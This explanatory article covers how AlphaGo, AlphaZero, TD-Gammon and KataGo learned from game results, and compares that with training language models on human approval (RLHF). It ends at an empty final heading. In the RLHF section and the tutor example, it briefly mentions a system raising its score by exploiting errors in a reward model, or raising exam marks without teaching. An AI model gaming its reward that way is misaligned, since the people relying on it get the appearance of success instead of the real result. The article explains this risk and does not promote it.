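# What superhuman game programs show about training AI past human judgment

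## Training on human judgment and training on results

Superhuman game programs reliably beat the best human players under stated conditions. The best known is AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go in 2017 with no human games to copy, and its successor AlphaZero learned chess and the Japanese game shogi by much the same method. A superhuman program can win nearly every game against professionals and still play some positions badly, so it can still be beaten.

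The programs matter outside board games because of how they learned. Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, largely to imitate human writing and to give answers that people approve of. AlphaGo Zero learned only from the results of its own games, without human examples or approval. The AlphaGo programs also played moves that professionals at first took for mistakes, such as Move 37 against Lee. For these reasons, people often cite the programs as proof that an AI system can surpass the people who judge it.

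### Reward, policy and value

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical score, the reward. The RLHF Book, an online textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, introduces it with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At each step the thermostat turns the heater on or off, then receives a reward of +1 if the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 if not. The policy is the rule that picks the action given the current temperature. At first the policy is more or less random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many attempts, training makes choices that led to more reward more likely, until the policy settles on something sensible, such as turning the heater on below 70 degrees and off otherwise.

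A value estimate is a prediction of how much reward is still to come. In the heater example, suppose the heater warms the room by one degree a minute and an attempt lasts ten minutes. Starting from 65 degrees, a good policy reaches 68 in the third minute and collects 8 points by the end. Starting from 60 degrees, it reaches 68 in the eighth minute and collects 3. Neither attempt brings any reward in the first two minutes, but the warmer room already has a higher value. A system that can estimate this difference can tell good actions from bad ones before any reward arrives.

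In Go, the reward is zero after every move until the end of the game, when it is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The policy gives a probability to each possible next move, and the value estimate predicts the winner from the position on the board. Early versions of AlphaGo used separate neural networks for the policy and the value estimate, and AlphaGo Zero combined them in one (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo Zero*, 2017).

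A language model's policy gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The standard setup is simpler than in a game, because each attempt is one question and one complete answer, and the model gets a single reward for the answer.

### Three sources of a training signal

A system can be trained without a reward by imitation, in which a person has already done the task and training makes the system more likely to do the same. Language models begin this way, by predicting the next word across a huge body of text. At this stage they write fluently but don't yet work as assistants. When the prompt was "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the untuned version of Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, answered "George W. Bush" and then continued with scraps of web text about other events and politicians. Developers fix much of this with more imitation,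 using examples of questions with good answers. The early AlphaGo also started by imitating thousands of games played by human amateurs and professionals. Training only by imitation treats a copied human error as correct.

In training on human approval, people judge what the system has done. The standard method for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control. In the experiments of *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which predate today's chatbots, a person watched two short clips of a system's behaviour and picked the better one. The person could also mark the clips as equal. If the person marked them as impossible to compare, the researchers left the pair out.

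OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 set the usual recipe for language models, which has three steps:

1. Developers tune the model on roughly 10,000 example answers, so that it responds to questions instead of merely continuing text.
2. People compare pairs of the model's answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts for this.
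3. The language model answers a further set of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each answer, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model turns a pile of choices into a score by means of a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. They assumed that each item has some hidden positive strength p, and that a judge picks item a over item b with probability p_a / (p_a + p_b). If each strength is written as the exponential of a score r, this becomes

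P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. People only have to choose between answers, not score them. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make those choices as probable as possible, with a penalty of −log P for each comparison, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. The penalty is about 0.13 if the model puts the preferred answer two points ahead and about 2.13 if it puts that answer two points behind.

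Adding the same number to every score changes nothing in the formula, so a score has no meaning by itself. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the reward model as a proxy that developers should test on comparisons that were not used to train it and by its effect on the trained system. The Elo ratings of chess and Go players use a formula of the same form, but the comparisons are games in which the rules determine the winner, while in RLHF a person chooses it.

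Human raters are a weak point in training on human judgment. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), preference labels are judgments that people make under instructions and time pressure, and two reasonable people may disagree. A rater may choose a longer answer because it looks more helpful, or reward a confident answer that is wrong.

Partly because the reward model is only a proxy, developers usually add a second term to the objective in the last step of RLHF. It subtracts a penalty for moving away from the model's starting point:

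average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and the developer chooses β. A large β keeps the system close to its starting model, which learned mostly from human text, while a small β gives it more room to raise its score, including by exploiting errors in the scoring. RLHF therefore often limits the system through both what raters approve and what people have already written.

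The remaining source is a checked result. After each attempt, some procedure determines whether it succeeded, and training rewards success without anyone judging the steps. In Go, the rules determine the winner. For language models, a program can compare an answer with a known solution or run code against tests, and developers now use such verifiable rewards widely for mathematics and programming.

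Training on checked results can still involve people. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) distinguishes judging an action before its consequences are known from measuring those consequences, and a person can do either. In the paper's example, an expert who reads a cake recipe and rates it is judging in advance, while someone who eats the cake and reports that it was tasty is measuring the result.

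### The ceiling argument

In its simple form, the argument against relying on human approval is that training steers a system away from better methods if raters think they are worse. Reinforcement learning makes higher-scoring behavior more likely, and in RLHF the score is a prediction of what raters prefer, so these methods get lower scores. The system may find one by chance, but training won't reinforce it.

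The ceiling on training from human judgment comes from errors that raters share. If move X is stronger than move Y but, say, 73 of 100 experts prefer Y, the reward model learns to score Y about one point above X, and the training that follows favours Y. Asking 10,000 experts only makes the wrong estimate more precise if 7,300 of them make the same mistake. Careless slips do much less damage. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* allowed for raters who err at some constant rate, however clear the difference between two clips. If one rater in ten picks at random and the rest judge correctly, the better option still wins by about 95 to 5.

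Silver and Sutton argue that relying on human prejudgment usually leads to "an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance", because the system cannot discover strategies that raters underrate. They make a related point about imitation. A system that learned to reason from expert answers of 5,000 years ago might have explained the physical world through spirits, and one that learned from the experts of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved past each of these views by experiment, and Silver and Sutton think an AI system must also test its inherited ideas against the world.

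The argument is weaker than it may seem, because the limit it sets is what raters can recognise, which is often well above what they can do themselves. Many people who could not write a good joke can pick the better of two, and RLHF was developed around tasks where quality is easier to recognise than to specify. A system could therefore perform better than its raters without exceeding what they can judge. The argument also assumes that the reward model learns the raters' mistakes along with their good sense. It might instead learn the sound part of their judgment and apply it in cases where they go wrong. How often that happens is an empirical question.

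The usual evidence that training on results removes the limit of human judgment comes from games. AlphaGo Zero began with random play, and after three days of games against itself it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and Hassabis said the method was strong because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". In a commentary quoted in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), the computer scientist Satinder Singh similarly concluded that systems built on reinforcement learning can do much better than systems that rely on human expertise.

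The 100–0 score is strong evidence that a program can do without human examples, but it tests the ceiling argument less directly. The losing program had begun by imitating human games, and DeepMind had not trained it on experts' approval of its moves, so the match did not compare training on approval with training on results. AlphaGo Zero also used one network instead of two and dropped its predecessor's hand-made features and fast random playouts, although Silver and Hassabis gave most of the credit to the change in the learning algorithm.

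It is harder to say how far this evidence applies beyond games. Silver and Sutton concede that systems like AlphaZero did not move from closed problems with one precisely defined reward to open-ended problems with many ill-defined ones. They expect measurable signals from the world to close this gap, such as exam results for a language tutor or heart rate and sleep for a health assistant. But an exam mark is only a proxy for knowing Spanish, unlike a win in Go, which is the whole aim of the game. A tutor could raise the mark without teaching much of the language. Silver and Sutton propose letting users' satisfaction adjust the reward over time, which may well work but brings human judgment back in.

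### The rules of Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones of their colour on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid of 361 points. Black moves first. Stones do not move once placed, but they can be captured. Stones of the same colour that are next to each other along the lines, not diagonally, form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A lone stone has four liberties in the middle of the board, three on the edge and two in a corner. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group is captured and removed. Another rule forbids moves that would restore an earlier position, so that players cannot capture and recapture the same stone forever.

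A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it. A group usually lives by enclosing two separate empty points, called eyes. To capture it, the opponent would have to fill both eyes, but can fill only one at a time. A stone played inside one eye has no liberties and captures nothing while the other eye stays open, so most rule sets forbid the move. A surrounded group with only one eye is dead if it can neither make a second eye nor connect to a living group, even while its stones remain on the board. Good players see this early and leave dead stones where they are, since capturing them would waste moves.

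The game ends when both players pass in turn. Under Chinese scoring, a player's total is the number of points their stones occupy plus their territory, the empty points that only their stones surround. White also receives points, usually five to eight, to compensate for moving second. Japanese scoring counts differently but nearly always gives the same winner. A win by one point counts the same as a win by fifty.

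Human Go players normally agree on which groups are dead and remove them before counting the score. The stricter Tromp–Taylor rules don't rely on agreement. Any stone still on the board counts for its owner, so a player who wants credit for killing a group has to finish capturing it. A short program can then determine the winner from the final position.

Players generally open near the corners, where two edges help enclose territory, and place their first stones on the third or fourth line from the edge. A stone closer to the edge secures too little territory, and one farther out leaves the territory open to invasion. Many games end before scoring because a player who sees no way to catch up resigns, which counts as a loss.

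## How a win or a loss teaches a program to play

A game of Go lasts about 150 moves, with about 250 legal choices at each, according to *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced AlphaGo. The rules give one result at the end, so a program that has lost still has to find out which of its moves were bad. It can't do this by trying every continuation, because 250 choices at each of 150 moves make about 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences, against about 10¹²⁴ for chess.

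Chess programs traditionally look some moves ahead and score the positions they reach with a formula that people wrote and tuned. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, traces this design from a 1952 paper by Alan Turing to Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The design did badly in Go, where positions are much harder to score. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), introduced in 2006, samples continuations from the current position instead of trying every move, and spends more of its time on the moves that do well in them. Go programs became much stronger, but for years they stayed at about the level of a strong amateur.

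### AlphaGo's training, stage by stage

DeepMind began by training a 13-layer policy network to imitate human players, using about 30 million positions from games between highly ranked players on KGS, an online Go server. After three weeks on 50 graphics chips (GPUs), the network picked the human's move in 57% of positions it had not seen, compared with 44% for the best earlier network.

The policy network then played against earlier versions of itself, and a rule called REINFORCE changed it according to the results. For every move a that the network made in a position s, the change to its weights was

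change ∝ z × gradient of log p(a|s)

where p(a|s) is the probability the network gave to the move, and z is +1 if it went on to win and −1 if it lost. The gradient is the direction that makes the move more likely. A win therefore makes every move of the game a little more likely, and a loss makes every move a little less likely.

This method can reinforce terrible moves, because a player can win in spite of them, but over many games the errors largely cancel. Suppose the network has won 550 of 1,000 games in which it tried move A, and 480 of 1,000 similar games in which it tried move B. Move A has been pushed up 550 times and down 450 times, a net gain of 100, while move B has a net loss of 40. The method needs a large number of games. DeepMind used 1.28 million, which took a day on 50 GPUs, and afterwards the network won more than 80% of its games against the version trained only by imitation.

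DeepMind first trained the value network to predict the winner from positions in complete human games, but the network memorised the games. Its error was 0.19 on positions from the training games and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions differ by a single stone but share one result, so a long game holds much less information about winning than its number of positions suggests. DeepMind then generated 30 million new games with the improved policy and took only one position from each. This made the errors on training and new positions nearly equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

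AlphaGo combined these networks in a search. Before each move it built a tree of possible continuations by running many simulations, each with four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the highest-scoring move at each turn (by the formula below) until the line leaves the tree.
2. Add the new position to the tree and run the policy network on it. The probabilities it gives to the legal moves are their priors.
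3. Estimate who is winning in the new position. AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one fast playout, in which a much smaller policy finishes the game at high speed.
4. Carry the estimate back up the line, updating each move's average result Q and its number of visits N.

The score that guides the first step is

score = Q + c × P × √(visits to all moves in the position) / (1 + N)

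where P is the move's prior, c is a constant that sets how much to explore, and Q counts from the viewpoint of the player to move. The bonus after Q is proportional to the prior, so the search starts with moves that the policy network rates highly. It shrinks as a move collects visits and grows slowly as the visits go elsewhere, so a neglected move eventually gets another look. When time ran out, AlphaGo played the move with the most visits, since a few odd evaluations can distort an average more easily than a count.

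The researchers used several older programs as benchmarks, including Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time, which relied on Monte Carlo tree search without deep networks.

| What chose the moves | Search | Result against Pachi |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier networks that only imitated humans | No | Won 11% |
| AlphaGo's imitation network | No | About 78% expected (rating 1,517 against 1,298) |
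| The same network after self-play | No | Won 85% |
| Policy and value networks, no fast playouts | Yes | Over 99% expected (rating 2,177) |
| Full AlphaGo on one machine (rating 2,890) | Yes | Won 99% after giving Pachi four free stones |

The expected figures come from Elo ratings in a tournament where Pachi ran 400,000 simulations per move. Pachi ran 100,000 in the match that produced the 85% figure, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Even so, the search clearly added far more strength than self-play added to the policy alone.

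AlphaGo's search worked better with priors from the imitation network than with priors from the self-play network, even though the self-play network was stronger. Silver, Huang and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. The finished AlphaGo therefore still relied on patterns learned from human play to choose which moves to examine first, though its value network benefited from self-play.

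### AlphaGo Zero's loop

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which dropped human games from training. Its single network takes the stones on the board and the recent history as input and outputs both the move probabilities p and the value estimate v. The search evaluates positions with v alone, without fast playouts.

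Training is a loop. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, with a search of 1,600 simulations (about 0.4 seconds) before each move. For every position the program stores the share of visits that each move received in the search, written π, and the eventual result z for the player to move. It then adjusts the network on positions from the latest 500,000 games to reduce the loss

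loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the winner. If v was 0.4, this term is 0.36 if the player won and 1.96 if the player lost. The middle term is smallest when the network's probabilities p equal the search's visit shares π. The last term is a small penalty on large weights θ, which limits overfitting. Its constant c is different from the c in the search. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the current best network and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them.

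### A search that corrects a bad prior

Suppose a position has two reasonable moves, A and B. The network gives A a prior of 90% and B a prior of 10%, but B is better. The positions after A evaluate to −0.2, a 40% chance of winning, and those after B to +0.4, a 70% chance. To keep the sums short, let every evaluation of a move return the same number, let c be 1, and let an untried move have a Q of 0. The first simulation goes to A because of its prior. Some of the later ones run as follows:

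| Simulation | Visits so far (A, B) | Score of A | Score of B | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 0 | −0.2 + 0.45 = 0.25 | 0 + 0.10 = 0.10 | A |
| 5 | 4, 0 | −0.2 + 0.36 = 0.16 | 0 + 0.20 = 0.20 | B |
| 6 | 4, 1 | −0.2 + 0.40 = 0.20 | 0.4 + 0.11 = 0.51 | B |
| 14 | 4, 9 | −0.2 + 0.65 = 0.45 | 0.4 + 0.04 = 0.44 | A |

After 40 simulations A has 9 visits and B has 31, so B's share is 78%, compared with the 10% the network gave it. After 1,600 simulations A's share is below 4%. Training then moves p towards these shares. With the 40-simulation shares as the target, the policy term of the loss is 1.81 for the old probabilities and would be 0.53 if the network matched the search. One update closes only a little of that gap, but similar positions come up in many games. Once B has a higher prior, the search reaches it sooner and has more simulations left to look further ahead.

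The correction depends on the value estimate. If the first evaluation of B had wrongly come out at −0.5, the search in this example would not have returned to B until simulation 69. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes a similar problem in KataGo, an open-source program that learns in much the same way. These programs mix random noise into the priors during training games, so that the search sometimes tries moves the network rates near zero. A good move found this way could get a poor first evaluation and no further simulations. KataGo therefore gives each such move a minimum number of simulations. It discounts the extra ones before training, because most of these moves are bad and the network should not learn to play them.

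### From one result to a lesson for every move

REINFORCE used only the game's result, so it made all of a player's moves more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. In AlphaGo Zero the result affects the policy indirectly, by training the value estimate, which averages over millions of games. The value estimates of positions further ahead determine Q, Q influences which moves the search visits, and the visit counts become the policy's training target. A game of 200 moves gives 200 separate policy targets. If the winner played a bad move, the target for that position can still favour a better one, provided the search found it.

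The search can improve on the network because it uses the exact rules to look ahead and evaluates many later positions instead of only the present one. When a line reaches the end of the game, the program scores it by the rules instead of estimating. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues therefore describe MCTS as a "policy improvement operator", a procedure that takes a policy and returns a stronger one. The fully trained network had a rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move, and 5,185 with search. On this scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

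AlphaGo Zero's designers still gave it the rules of Go, with Tromp–Taylor scoring, which it used to look ahead and to score finished games. They also matched the network's structure to the board's grid and used the fact that a rotated or reflected Go board is equivalent to the original. They did not tell it which moves were good. A network of the same design that learned to predict human moves predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

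The value and policy halves of the loss compete for computing time. Each game gives the value estimate only one noisy result, so many quick games are best for training it. The policy needs long searches, because the result of a short search rarely differs enough from the prior to be useful for training. Wu eased this conflict by running a full search on only a quarter of the turns and a fast one on the rest. The policy is trained on the full searches, while the fast ones allow more games to be finished for training the value estimate. Without this change, KataGo needed about 1.37 times as much training to reach the same strength.

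### AlphaZero and the scale of training

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017; journal version 2018), Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied the loop to chess and shogi as well as Go, and called the program AlphaZero. Since chess games can end in draws, z can also be 0, and v predicts the average result instead of the chance of winning. AlphaZero doesn't use rotated or reflected boards, because pawns move in only one direction. It also drops the 400-game test, so the newest network always plays the next games. The settings were the same for all three games, except for exploration noise, which depended on the typical number of legal moves.

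| Program and game | Self-play games | Simulations per move | Training time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, first run | 4.9 million | 1,600 | 3 days | 64 GPUs for network training |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 1,600 | 40 days | 64 GPUs for network training |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 800 | 9 hours | 5,000 TPUs for self-play, 64 for network training |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 800 | 12 hours | Same |
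| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 800 | 34 hours | Same |
| KataGo, Go | 4.2 million | 100 to 1,000 | 19 days | At most 28 GPUs |

TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks. AlphaZero's rows show short training times because thousands of chips played games in parallel. KataGo narrowly surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero. Wu estimates that KataGo used about 1.4 GPU-years, roughly a fiftieth of ELF OpenGo's computation. Some of the reduction came from Go-specific inputs, such as markers for a common capturing sequence. KataGo's later networks are much stronger and took much longer to train. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), a paper on attacks against KataGo, puts their training at more than 15,000 GPU-days, compared with 513 for the 2019 version.

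During play, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program with a hand-built evaluation, examined 70 million. Silver, Hubert and colleagues attribute AlphaZero's strength despite this smaller search to its network, which directs the search to the most promising lines, and to the averaging in MCTS. A conventional search assumes best play by both sides and passes a single position's score up the tree, so one badly wrong evaluation can decide the move. MCTS averages many evaluations, so their errors tend to cancel.

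Averaging the evaluations in a search does not cancel the errors they share. If the network misjudges a whole type of position in the same direction, the average will be wrong in that direction too. Self-play can correct the mistake only if the training games reach such positions and their results differ from the network's predictions.

### Rewarding a win or rewarding the margin

The rules of Go also give a margin of victory, which holds more information than the result alone. AlphaGo and its successors were rewarded only for winning, whatever the margin. Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) observe in *Leela Zero Score* that programs with this reward often give away points in the endgame once the win is safe.

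Rewarding the margin of victory would change what the program tries to do. Suppose a quiet move wins by half a point 95% of the time and otherwise loses by half a point, while an invasion wins by 30 points 60% of the time and otherwise loses by 10. The average margin is 0.45 points for the quiet move and 14 for the invasion. A program that maximises the average margin chooses the invasion and loses eight times as often as it would with the quiet move.

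KataGo uses the margin mostly as a prediction target. Besides the winner, its network learns to predict the final score and which player will own each point of the board. Wu gives the example of a game lost by misjudging one region. The final ownership map shows exactly where the network's prediction was wrong, which the result alone does not. Without these extra targets, KataGo needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength. The program computes both from the finished board, so they make the training signal more detailed without relying on anyone's opinion of the moves.

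KataGo also adds a small bonus for the margin to the ±1 for the result:

bonus = c × 0.64 × arctan((x − x₀) / b)

Here x is the final margin, x₀ is the margin the network predicts at the start of the search, b is the width of the board, and c is 0.4 or 0.5. The arctangent flattens out, so the bonus stays between −c and +c. With c at 0.5 on a full-size board, finishing ten points above the prediction adds about 0.15 and 100 points above adds 0.44, while winning instead of losing is worth 2. KataGo might therefore give up several percentage points of winning chance for ten likely extra points, but it won't risk an even game for a huge margin. Wu added the bonus to make the program more useful for analysing human games and for handicap games. His comparison runs did not separately test its effect on strength.

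Pasqualini and colleagues tested the score margin as the main target. They modified Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, to predict and maximise the margin, and trained it on a 9-by-9 board for 1.4 million self-play games. They still judged new networks against old ones by games won rather than by margin. The program learned to play sensibly but stopped improving early. They compared it with SAI, a similar program with a win-based target. It won about 48% of its games against a version of SAI rated about 3,000, and 15.5% against one rated about 3,500.

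It also lost 14 of 15 games to Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and one of the paper's co-authors, although it had a clear advantage in several of them. Its only win came in one of the five games where it had 20,000 simulations per move instead of 400. In balanced positions it repeatedly tried to enlarge its lead when a narrow win was available, and lost as a result.

The match is weak evidence about strength because it involved a single opponent, and the comparison with SAI rests on one training run on a small board. A run with other settings might have got further. The overreaching is harder to attribute to the settings, because an average-margin reward favours that kind of gamble. Like the win, the margin comes from the rules and involves no human judgment, but it rewards risks that a player trying only to win should refuse.

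## Moves that experts took for mistakes

A program trained on the results of games can learn to choose moves that strong players reject. This happened in backgammon more than twenty years before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol.

### Backgammon's opening plays

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their checkers in opposite directions along a track of 24 points. A lone checker on a point is exposed, because an opponent who lands on it sends it back to the far end. Two or more checkers on a point are safe and block the opponent. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a program that learned the game by playing against itself. A single network estimates the expected result of a position, and the program plays the legal move that leads to the best estimate. Training moves each estimate towards the next one and the last estimate towards the actual result, so information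 about who won gradually spreads back to earlier positions.

One version of TD-Gammon received only the raw board as input. After 200,000 games it played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games. Adding Neurogammon's hand-made features to the input made TD-Gammon much stronger than Neurogammon.

For about 30 years, nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", which meant using the 1 to move a checker from their 6 point to their 5 point. The opponent would probably hit it there, but if they missed, it could become part of a strong block. TD-Gammon rated "splitting" higher, which uses the 1 to move a rearmost checker from the 24 point to the 23 point. Bill Robertie, a former world champion, published the program's analysis in 1992. A few top players tried the split and won tournaments with it, and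 by 1995 slotting had almost vanished from tournament play. Some players had gone back to slotting with a 2-1 by 2006, so the old view may have been partly right for that roll.

In a second case, from the final of the 1988 World Cup of Backgammon, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4, which gave him four moves of four points each. He used two of them to hit an opposing checker and the other two to make a block on his 7 point. Three world-class commentators, including Robertie, approved, so a program trained on their approval would have learned the same play. TD-Gammon also chose the hit but used the other two moves to advance a pair of checkers from the 21 point to the 17 point. By traditional standards, this abandoned a better defensive position and passed up a better block.

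A rollout supported TD-Gammon's choice. In a rollout, the program plays each candidate position to the end thousands of times with different dice and compares the average results. TD-Gammon's move came out ahead by nearly a tenth of a point, where a normal win is worth one point. The program's direct estimates are often wrong by that much or more, but the errors for two similar positions tend to be about equal and cancel when it compares them.

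A rollout can be wrong because the program plays both sides and might play one position badly. Tesauro considers this a minor problem in practice, and most experts accepted the rollout result for the 4-4. The evidence for splitting is stronger because people also won with it.

TD-Gammon found these plays when it was not clearly better than the best humans. In its last test session, it lost to Robertie by one point over 40 games. Kit Woolsey, one of the top-ranked players, thought it was far better than he was in unclear positions but still weaker in some technical ones. So a program can correct an error that experts share before it surpasses them overall.

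### Move 37

In the second game against Lee, on 10 March 2016, AlphaGo played Black. Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. Players often use shoulder hits against stones on the third line. AlphaGo played this one on the fifth line, against a white stone on the fourth, which is conventionally thought to give the opponent too much territory along the side.

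The two English-language commentators were startled, and one said he had taken the move for a mistake. Michael Redmond, a nine-dan professional (the highest rank), later called it creative and unique. Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 the previous October, found the move odd at first but soon thought it beautiful. According to ITPro's *‘A definitive preview of the AI era’*, the move was decisive, and Lee took about 15 minutes to reply.

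The professionals' accounts of the game give reason to doubt that the move was "decisive." An Younggil, an eight-dan professional, called Lee's answer to the shoulder hit "exquisite" and thought control of the game changed hands several times before the endgame. But Lee said the same day that he had never felt ahead, according to the British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016).

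DeepMind's David Silver said afterwards that AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play Move 37. The estimate came from the policy network trained to predict human moves, so it measures how unusual the move was, and a terrible move could have received the same figure. letranconghung's *The move that taught a machine to dream* presents it as the probability "under any human model", but it came from one network that had learned from online games. Such small probabilities are also hard to check, since a move correctly given a 1 in 10,000 chance would be played about once in 10,000 similar positions.

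The 1 in 10,000 figure shows how far AlphaGo's search had to go beyond human habits. Under the search formula in the published version of AlphaGo, when two moves evaluate equally well, the search visits the one with a prior of 10% about 1,000 times before it first tries the one with a prior of 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo ran enough simulations to reach such moves, and it played the move with the most visits, so Move 37 must have evaluated well once the search reached it.

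### Slack moves, early invasions and sacrifices

Late in the same game, AlphaGo's move 167 seemed to give Lee a fighting chance, and commentators called it a blatant mistake. An Younggil suggested afterwards that moves like this, which look slack, might be better understood as "a declaration of victory". AlphaGo was rewarded only for winning, so it lost nothing by giving up points if that made the win more certain.

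Some slack moves may not even make a win more likely. If one move wins by eight points and another by two, and both win 99% of the time, AlphaGo's reward gives it no reason to prefer the first. The experts were right that these moves lost points, but wrong to take the loss as a sign that AlphaGo was in trouble. People judge positions by points because they cannot estimate winning chances precisely enough to see when a smaller lead is safer.

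Go players often claim a corner with a stone on the 4-4 point, the intersection four lines from both edges. The opponent can usually live in that corner by playing on the 3-3 point, but textbooks advised waiting, because the invader gained only a little territory while the other player built a wall facing the centre that would help in later fights. Master, a later version of AlphaGo that beat professionals online at the turn of 2017, invaded early in the game. It also left out two customary moves along the second line that gained a few points but strengthened the opponent's wall and gave up the initiative. Professionals soon adopted the early invasion, and it became a standard opening.

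Fan found more such moves in games that AlphaGo played against itself. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, his commentary on those games, he assures readers that White's 20th move in one game is not a misprint. He writes that another move in that game would strike professionals as soft.

In chess, AlphaZero became known for its sacrifices. As a rule of thumb, players count a queen as worth about nine pawns, a rook five, and a bishop or knight three. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report that in several games AlphaZero gave up pieces for a long-term strategic advantage, and suggest that its evaluation depended more on context than the fixed rules of earlier programs did. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) discusses a strategic queen sacrifice by AlphaZero. These moves are weaker evidence of a shared human error than the cases in Go and backgammon, because strong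 players have always made sacrifices, and AlphaZero's contradicted the rule of thumb more than the judgment of masters.

### Lee's move 78

Lee, playing White, was apparently losing the fourth game when he wedged a stone into the centre of Black's position at move 78. Gu Li, a nine-dan professional, called it a "divine move" and said he had not foreseen it. AlphaGo replied badly at move 79 but still estimated its chance of winning at 70%. At move 87 the estimate suddenly dropped, and AlphaGo played a series of very bad moves. Lee was ahead by move 92, and AlphaGo resigned after move 180.

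DeepMind later said that AlphaGo had also put the chance of a human playing this move at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo's search uses these probabilities for the opponent's moves as well as its own, so it spent little time on lines in which Lee played there. David Ormerod, who covered the match for the website Go Game Guru, offered a similar explanation.

A low prior explains why AlphaGo did not anticipate the move, but not why the estimate stayed at 70% after it was played, when every simulation started from a position that included the stone. Either the value network misjudged the position, or the search also ran too few simulations of the moves that should have followed.

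The bad moves after move 87 probably have the same cause as the slack moves. A reward for winning gives no credit for losing narrowly, so a program that estimates it will probably lose isn't rewarded for keeping the score close. It may choose a move that wins only if the opponent blunders, even when the obvious reply leaves it further behind. Against a human, staying close often gives a better chance of winning, because people make mistakes late in long games.

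### What shows that a move was good

AlphaGo won the game in which it played move 37, and Lee won the game in which he played move 78, but neither result is much evidence of how good the move was. AlphaGo won the match 4–1 and might have won game two with an ordinary 37th move. Since AlphaGo answered move 78 poorly, Lee's win doesn't show that the move would have worked against the best reply. If a move raised the chance of winning from 50% to 53%, a researcher would need roughly 2,200 games with that move and as many with the alternative to separate the gain from luck.

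Analysis by a stronger program comes closer to this test, because it examines many continuations of each move. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have made one other exchange of moves before playing the same shoulder hit as Move 37. This is good evidence that the move was sound, because KataGo did not learn from AlphaGo's games or from human ones. The note doesn't give winning chances for other moves, though, so it doesn't show how much Move 37 gained.

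KataGo can also be wrong. The thesis *Analyzing KataGo* tested it on endgame positions for which a solver had computed perfect play, and KataGo succeeded in 90.8% of its matches against the solver. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) cites a similar result in awari, a board game with a perfect-play database. Two top programs that people had assumed to be almost perfect chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time. No such database exists for the middle of a Go game, so an engine's evaluation of Move 37 remains an estimate. KataGo also learns in much the same way as AlphaGo's successors, so it may make similar errors.

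Experts can sometimes check a program's surprising judgment without an engine. In the fifth game, which AlphaGo won as White, an opening sequence left professionals unsure who had done better. Shortly afterwards, AlphaGo put its chance of winning at 56%. DeepMind's *Challenge Match*, a commentary by Fan, describes how the veteran professional Nie Weiping evaluated the result of the sequence. He imagined removing four white stones and four corresponding black ones, which made the position easier to judge, and concluded that AlphaGo had been right to favour White.

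### Whether experts learned from the programs

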